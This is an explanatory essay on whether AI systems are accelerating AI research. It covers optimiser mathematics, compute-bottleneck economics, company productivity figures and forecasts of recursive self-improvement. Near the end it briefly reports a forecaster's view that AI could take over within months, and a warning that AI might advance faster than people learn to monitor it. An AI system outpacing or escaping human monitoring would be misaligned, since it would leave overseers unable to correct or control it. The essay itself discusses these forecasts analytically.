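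The gains that Google put to use came from other work, including speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. To multiply large matrices, a kernel cuts them into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles, and the developers timed it on real hardware. It made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, without changing the number of multiplications. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

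AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A job may need a lot of memory and little processing power, or the reverse, so a poor assignment leaves machines with spare capacity that no job can use. The new rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The developers tested it on past workloads in a simulator and then measured its effect across the data centres, without having to prove a theorem about scheduling.

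This is an example of AI improving AI, since Gemini models proposed the code that sped up Gemini's training. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as evidence that parts of the self-improvement loop are already engineering practice. But a 1% saving in training time contributes little to further improvement. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive 1% savings, and a kernel can't keep getting faster once it is near the chip's limit.

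### Polynomials in the optimiser

Some mathematics does help with training. The best recent example is Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. An optimiser is a rule for changing a model's numbers after each batch of training data. For each matrix in the model, Muon starts with a proposed change, which is also a matrix. This change usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal so that the model also learns from the weak directions.

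The standard way of calculating these strengths, known as singular values, is slow on AI chips. Muon avoids it by applying a polynomial to the whole matrix several times, which requires only matrix multiplication. The polynomial acts on each strength x as

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A weak direction with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. A more traditional polynomial, 1.5x − 0.5x³, would have raised it only to 0.22 in two steps. But Muon's polynomial never converges. The next step takes 0.99 to 0.71, and later steps keep changing it. Jordan and colleagues had tuned the coefficients numerically, and training worked well enough with strengths that were only roughly equal.

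Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, replaced the tuning with a method based on a theorem. They use a different polynomial at each step, chosen to minimize the largest possible error, given the earlier steps. They proved that choosing the best polynomial one step at a time also gives the best overall sequence, which isn't true of most problems. They also adjusted the method to account for rounding in bfloat16. When they trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, their method consistently gave better results than Muon's original polynomial.

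The theorem improves one calculation inside Muon. It doesn't explain why equalising the strengths helps a model learn. The evidence that it helps, and by how much, comes from experiments. Researchers at the AI company Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed only about half the computing power of the usual optimiser. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned the competing optimisers more carefully and found that the best optimisers of this kind gave a speed-up of 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

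A theory of deep learning could be worth more than any single algorithm, because it could let developers skip unnecessary experiments. A partial example already exists. Before training a model, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The best settings normally shift as models grow, and trying many of them on a large model is very expensive. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used a mathematical analysis of infinitely wide networks to work out how to scale the settings so that the best ones stay roughly the same. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the main training run.

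Real networks have a finite width, so Yang and colleagues still had to train models to test the predictions. The theory also doesn't cover many other choices, such as which data to use.

### How often better algorithms matter

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) give a sense of how often theoretical advances have made a large difference. They traced the history of more than 100 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. About half had barely improved, but 14% had improved so much that people could tackle problems that had been out of reach.

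The share of families that had improved faster than computer hardware was larger for bigger problems. It was only 18% for inputs of 1,000 items, but 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. These figures probably overstate the contribution of theory, because Sherry and Thompson mostly compared growth rates and assumed that constant factors stayed the same, so even a galactic algorithm counts as progress.

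Their record comes from human researchers, so it can't show how quickly AI will find better algorithms, but it does suggest that the gains will be very uneven. AI might greatly improve the few calculations that still have a lot of room for improvement and find nothing useful in the rest. For the loop to compound, some of the large gains would have to be in calculations that account for much of the cost of AI research.

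Aaronson wrote on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI had released that week. But he thought that anyone who dwelt on this misunderstood how mathematics "eventually pulls the rest of science and technology" along with it. He expected that once mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions, they would find many uses for those ideas, some practical.

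Muon supports his view, but also shows how long a mathematical result can take to become useful in AI. It repeatedly applies a polynomial derived from a method that Günther Schulz published in 1933 for inverting matrices, about 90 years before anyone used it to train a language model. Delays like that would make the loop far too slow to matter for AI. AI systems might shorten them by searching old and new mathematics for ideas that suit today's chips, but they would still have to test those ideas on real models.

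## Can AI research advance by reasoning alone?

Two days after Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued on X that AI would soon take over AI research, which he considered far less demanding than proving the hypothesis. Hindustan Times quoted him as writing that today's models "are clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". He also wrote that they would be superhuman at improving themselves.

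As a precedent, Wang pointed to OpenAI's o3 model, which began to ace the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, in December 2024. Wang thinks the AIME's hardest problems take more raw intelligence than everyday programming or business tasks. Models still lacked the specialist knowledge and practical skills for those tasks, but developers filled many of these gaps over the next two years. According to Business Today's summary of his account, AI has now nearly solved coding.

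The argument combines three claims of unequal strength. Saying that AI proved the hypothesis leaves out Alpöge, who chose the approach and guided the early work. The claim that AI research takes less brilliance is easier to accept, since many of the field's successful ideas fit into a few lines of code. Skill at hard problems may also carry over to easier ones, although in Wang's own example that took two years. Even if all three are true, they don't show that research would go much faster.

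Suppose a project needs ten experiments, and each result determines what to try next. Each experiment takes two weeks of thinking and programming and then two weeks to run on computer chips, so the project takes 40 weeks. An AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would still need 20 weeks. It could finish sooner only if better thinking made some experiments shorter or unnecessary.

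Wang listed the remaining hurdles for AI as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". His conclusion about speed therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

### What an experiment involves

Suppose someone proposes a new activation function, a simple formula that a neural network applies to the numbers passing through it. To find out whether it helps, a researcher might:

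1. Train one model with the old formula and one with the new, on the same data.
2. Try several learning rates for each, because the best setting may differ.
3. Compare how much computation each needs to reach the same error on text that neither has seen.
4. Repeat the comparison on larger models to see whether the advantage grows or shrinks.
5. Combine the new formula with other recent improvements.

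Nobody has a theory that predicts the outcome precisely, because it depends on how millions or billions of adjustable numbers respond to text that people happened to write.

Skipping any of these steps can lead to a wrong conclusion. Researchers long believed that the simplest optimiser was inherently worse than its usual replacement at training transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Later work found only a very small gap once the settings were right. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from each of several changes separately and multiplied the results, which suggested that a model with all of them would need 21.7 times less computation. When they combined the changes, it needed only 7.9 times less.

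Results from small models can also mislead researchers about large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing budget between a larger model and more training data. The rule put too much of the budget into model size, partly because they derived it from small models. In 2022 another group found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Under this rule, known as "Chinchilla", a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan tested, but at the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, Kaplan's rule takes 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same result.

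That budget was about 1.3 × 10²² operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need a little over a year to perform that many, but only 25 seconds to perform 10¹⁶, around the size of the smallest runs in the study. The largest companies' training runs are far bigger. They use whole data centres, but the main training phase for the most powerful systems in 2025 still took several months, according to Forethought. A company can't test many ideas at that size.

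### Unlimited thinking on a fixed number of chips

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research each month and K the compute available for experiments. Measure both against today's level, so that each starts at 1. If the two inputs have equal weight, monthly research output is

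F = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace compute.

The formula is simpler than it looks when σ is 0.5, because both (σ − 1)/σ and σ/(σ − 1) then equal −1. With compute fixed at 1, output is

F = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/L)

A hundred times as much thinking gives an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. As L grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. This is the same limit as in the project with ten experiments, where instant thinking removed only half of the time.

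If σ is 0.8, the inner exponent is −0.25 and the outer one is −4:

F = (½ + ½ × L^(−0.25))^(−4)

Unlimited thinking again removes the second term, leaving (½)^(−4), or 16. If σ is 2, the formula becomes (½ + ½ × √L)². The term with L then grows instead of vanishing, so output has no ceiling. An elasticity of exactly 1 needs a separate formula, in which output is the square root of L.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
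|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity σ is below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.9, it is 512. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value equivalent to about 0.83 and gets a ceiling of around 30.

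The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Raising the weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to about 5 at 0.8. At an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling, but fixed compute would still cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns parameter to a third of their value, which puts them all below 1.

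These limits cap the pace of research, not how good AI can become. A company working at 16 times today's pace could still achieve a great deal in a year, but its gains wouldn't keep raising that pace unless ideas got easier to find as software improved.

The assumption of "unlimited thinking" is also generous, because AI researchers run on chips too. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

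### Two answers from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of renting chips.

Whitfill and Wu's method relies on how companies respond to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that can replace staff with chips will buy many more chips per employee. If the relative price of labour doubles, compute per employee should double with an elasticity of 1 and rise about sixfold with their estimate of 2.58. With an elasticity that high, a shortage of compute wouldn't stop an explosion.

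Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because a test that was once large enough to be informative about the best systems may become too small as models grow. If chips fall to half their price but the largest model needs ten times as much compute, one full-size test costs five times as much. In their data, the price of such a test rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't easily replace large experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

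The same companies therefore appear to face either no ceiling or the lowest one possible, depending on whether researchers need raw compute or full-size tests. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. If raw compute were what mattered, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. However, the version that includes run size relies on worse data.

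The main gap in the data is research compute, which companies keep secret. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this effectively assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. They also pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

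The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but in the formula with equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 instead of none. The margin of error includes 1.

More recent theory hasn't settled this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human researchers, but leaves limits on compute for experiments and training to future work.

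### Gains that appear only at scale

Researchers may need full-size tests if the best ideas don't show their value in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues examined this possibility by breaking down a well-known estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from small transformers and measured the loss. Most of the changes had saved less than half of the computation. Even with generous estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

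They found that most of the missing progress came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and updates a running memory, while a transformer compares words with one another directly. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, which takes more computation. They extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and got a factor of 352.

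Together with the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's and several smaller improvements, this brings the total improvement to about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the two changes whose benefits grow with scale. For someone using only 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's Law would give in ten years.

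This matters for the loop because some apparent progress in software comes from having more chips. For example, a developer could train the same type of model every year with a larger budget, using a transformer that runs only part of its network for each word. This design would make the models twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any budget, but compared with an LSTM, they would seem to get 63% more efficient every year. Nobody would have discovered anything after the first year, so the apparent progress would stop if the budget stopped growing.

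Promising ideas may also be hard to recognise at small scale. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the usual one at 10¹⁶ operations, but its relative efficiency rises by 50% with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² operations it would be nearly six times as efficient. A researcher with one chip would see only the poor result and give up on the method. Gundlach and colleagues think such algorithms may exist, but they haven't identified one. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports his University of Chicago team's finding that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm.

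The study by Gundlach and colleagues has the problem it describes, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and they extrapolated the results to budgets up to a million times larger than their smallest runs. A small error in the trend would change the factor of 352 considerably. They also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

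### Choosing better experiments

People who expect an intelligence explosion argue that AI could learn more from the same compute. They don't usually claim that it could do without experiments. Forethought suggests that plentiful AI researchers would catch bugs before a run began, use compute on the most promising ideas and stop each experiment as soon as it had produced the important result.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI already chooses experiments better than people do, using eight research tasks that included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested described an experiment, a separate model wrote all the code and ran it on a single H100 chip, and the AI read the report and decided what to try next. It had 40 hours of computing on the chip and five days in total. At least two human experts attempted each task under the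 same conditions, with the same model doing their programming.

The best AI, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. For example, it could match an expert's final score after about 17 hours of computing instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the AI's lead might be small. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

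In the production function, this is like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on the pace of research would rise from 2 to 4.6. It would keep rising if AI kept getting better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they put that trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's estimated chance of a runaway loop driven by better experimental choices alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this use of the trend naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that the tasks reflect research on the most advanced systems.

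The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true because, when a project is running into diminishing returns, reaching the same score in half the time may raise the final score only slightly.

The tasks also don't test the hardest part of the dispute, which is whether an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments of this size could predict which of its discoveries would help a model thousands of times larger. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback that were easy to score, and 40 hours on one chip is less than half a percent of the typical 2023 training budget.

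### Smaller and cheaper tests

Forethought argues that AI might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how well a method it had already chosen would work at a larger scale. Picking the best of many new methods is harder, because their ranking may change as the models grow.

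Even reliable small tests might give only a one-off speed-up. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one used to take. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the ratio stays at a thousand, this doesn't change whether gains compound. For small tests to affect that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from them, so that a ten-thousandth of full size was enough, and then a hundred-thousandth.

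More efficient software also means each test needs less computing power. If a better algorithm let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu argue that this doesn't help if researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the best models, because the company will also use the better algorithm to train a better model. Suppose its research chips can run ten full-size tests a year. An algorithm that doubles efficiency would allow 20 tests of the old size, but if the largest model also becomes twice as demanding to train, the company can still run only ten full-size tests.

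A company can use part of a gain in training efficiency to build a larger model and the rest to finish training sooner. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and the company uses a factor of ten to build a more powerful system and a factor of three to shorten a training run from two months to about 20 days. Doing this repeatedly could keep shortening the cycle, but each generation would be a smaller advance.

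Researchers could also concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions, better tools or short bursts of extra training. Forethought raises the possibility that AI would abandon machine learning and design its successors explicitly, with no training at all. Human researchers who wrote systems' rules by hand, in the earlier tradition of symbolic AI, never produced anything comparable to today's models, but advanced AI might succeed where they failed.

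### How much faster?

A commenter on Jacob Hilton's post *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* gave a more modest estimate, that fully automating research engineering (programming and running experiments) would make AI progress perhaps three times as fast at a minimum. The commenter didn't explain how they arrived at this number, and noted that AI would need to be good at some work that can't be checked formally.

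The pace of AI research could triple even with a fairly severe shortage of compute. With equal weights, the ceiling is above 3 whenever the elasticity is above about 0.61. A tripling would be a very large change for the companies involved, but it could still be a one-off speed-up.

More chips wouldn't remove every delay either. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run gives researchers more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only lets them run more experiments in each round. Ho and Whitfill likewise point out that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

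Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the role of compute directly, by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. One reader doubted that this would add much to existing machine-learning research. The experiment would at least avoid the guesses about secret spending that weaken estimates based on company data. But only a few companies can afford the training runs needed to learn which discoveries still help at the largest scale.

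## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, how well AI performs on specific research tasks, and how quickly their models are improving. Only the last of these can show whether research as a whole has sped up, because the other two can rise steeply while the pace of progress barely changes.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 30 days of programming. If AI takes over all the programming and does it 50 times as fast, those 30 days shrink to less than one, but the project still takes about 71, so the team finishes only 1.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Much of the remaining time would go on experiments, which need computing power, and on deciding what to try next. If ideas are also getting harder to find, a team working 1.4 times as fast might only keep AI improving at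 its old rate.

### How much of the work does Claude do?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines of code that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

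The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The fifth not traced to Claude would be 1.6 times the 2024 total, so the amount of such code may have grown too, although software generates some of it automatically. Much of Claude's share therefore seems to be code that people would not otherwise have written. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Human review of the code has also become a bottleneck.

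In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people tend to overestimate this kind of gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an influential 2025 study that found AI made experienced programmers less productive.

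In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, and outsiders can't check the figures.

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus objected that Anthropic had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control", and that human-level AI would need new ideas. Anthropic answers this type of objection by arguing that most AI progress is incremental. On this view, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at this. But some of those steps take a lot of computing power, however quickly Claude writes the code.

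### Fifty-two times faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

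The figure of 52 measures the speed of the code, not the speed of Claude's work or of AI research. It also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up and considers the comparison between models more informative.

Code that experts have already improved is a harder test. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time by a factor of 33 through 82 successive improvements. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs about $2,500, although METR considers the figure very uncertain.

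METR then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions. At the estimated rate, $10,000 would have paid for people to make about four improvements of 1% each.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps you pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it clears them quickly, and you still have to climb for the rest. The speedup lasts only if later robots can reach higher branches before the lower ones are bare. This could explain why an agent can make neglected code 52 times as fast but add little to code that experts have worked on for years. AlphaEvolve, for example, saved Google about 1% of training time.

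### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

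The intern still needed a lot of help. On tasks of two to four hours, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Even in October, the agents failed or needed help more than half the time.

OpenAI also reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If a researcher has four agents each try a different version of an idea and discards three of the versions, agent workdays go up even if the result arrives no sooner.

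OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the models useful, but it doesn't show how much faster they make discoveries.

### When the goal isn't fixed

AI agents do best when someone can score the result. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people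 had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Open-ended research often has no such score. Chen and colleagues found that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check. An agent might therefore do all the engineering in a project and still reach a conclusion that experts would reject.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a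 strong choice, the models won only about 20%. The models may therefore help when a project has gone wrong, but they weren't yet ready to replace a researcher who was doing well.

### A straight line or a curve?

Individual tests stop measuring AI progress once models reach the top of the scale, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024.

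Each doubling of a model's effective compute (its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) adds roughly the same number of points, so steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line over time. A self-reinforcing loop would bend the line upwards, because each doubling would arrive sooner than the last.

An acceleration could be hard to see at first. At a steady 15 points a year, the best score would rise by 30 points in two years. If the second year's gain were 20% larger than the first, it would rise by 33. The extra three points are about three times the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so one unusually good or bad release could hide a real acceleration or make steady progress look like one.

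AI need not be speeding up its own research to explain the current rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They also cite estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that training compute grows four- to fivefold. Together these would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than Epoch observes. AI may still be contributing. If people alone would have made slower progress as ideas got harder to find, AI's help could be keeping the rate steady.

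### A doubling that lasts

In a September 2026 system card (a report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is a demanding test, and it rightly excludes a single impressive model and any acceleration that comes from buying more chips. Todd had raised both concerns in May, warning in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was only one data point, and that its abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

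More recent evidence suggests that the pace of improvement has nearly doubled. On 5 November, METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic's test scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Huxiu puts the pace at 1.9 times the historical trend and notes that other explanations remain possible.

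If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old trend. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI has not caused a doubling, but the estimate is too rough to rule one out.

Faster progress at Anthropic also wouldn't necessarily steepen Epoch's line, which tracks the best model from any company. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders without affecting the line while it catches up.

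Outsiders have little chance of checking METR's result. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. The company was due to begin trading on the stock market two weeks later. Chen and colleagues describe a wider problem that people outside the leading companies can observe self-improvement there only through what those companies choose to publish.

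The assessment nevertheless changed many forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he asks why a particular set of points on a graph should have changed anyone's forecast so much. Small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can change the predicted dates a lot.

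### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's gains feed back strongly enough to sustain an acceleration without any additional people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how much efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort
- how much each extra point on Epoch's index increases research effort
- how many points a given improvement in efficiency adds to the index

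An acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. If the return to research is 1, as they estimate, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or growth will slow. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The evidence from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. If AI then quadrupled their productivity by the time of Opus 4.8, as the staff survey suggested, each point raised it by about 9%. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, a little over half the strength the loop needs.

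Both the fourfold gain and the return to research are open to dispute, so the table repeats the calculation with a twofold gain, and with the lowest and highest published estimates of how fast algorithms improve.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Loop strength if AI doubles productivity | Loop strength if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

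The loop sustains itself only if the fastest estimate of progress is combined with the larger productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger gain is very likely an overestimate, and writing code is only part of research, so the other combinations are more plausible.

However, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by 15% in total and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points raised productivity by about 17%. The loop would then already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain per point has probably been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

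In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress its most uncertain part, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper calls on companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, which would narrow the range of estimates considerably.

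### Naam's objection

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the usual measurements exaggerate AI's abilities, even before anyone uses them to calculate a feedback loop. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a task takes a person if an AI can complete it with a given probability. Anthropic says the time horizon has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it should have doubled between June and October 2026.

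In September, Naam (2026) set out his doubts about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. After OpenAI and Google released new data, he reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time had grown somewhat, but far less than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. He attributes the difference to tests needing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier parts of real work. He also uses data from Google but almost none from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published enough detail.

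If Naam is right, each point on an index like Epoch's adds less to real research than it seems to, which would weaken the loop. But his evidence covers only four months and depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours, from 23% to 46%, which is still far below 80%. Their 80% horizon could therefore have stayed short while they became much more useful to researchers who were willing to step in.

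The tasks may also have changed. As agents improve, people tend to give them vaguer and harder work, so their success rate can stay level or fall. A fairer comparison would give old and new agents the same sample of real tasks.

### Pachocki's proposed limit

People at the leading companies increasingly talk as if AI research has begun to speed itself up. The Random Archivist's personal blog post *2027* quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It adds that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. It also reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The rating describes what the model can do and doesn't measure the pace of research.

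On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could start to speed up its own development as soon as 2027, and advance faster than people learn to monitor it. He proposed that companies agree on common limits and stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He didn't suggest a specific limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

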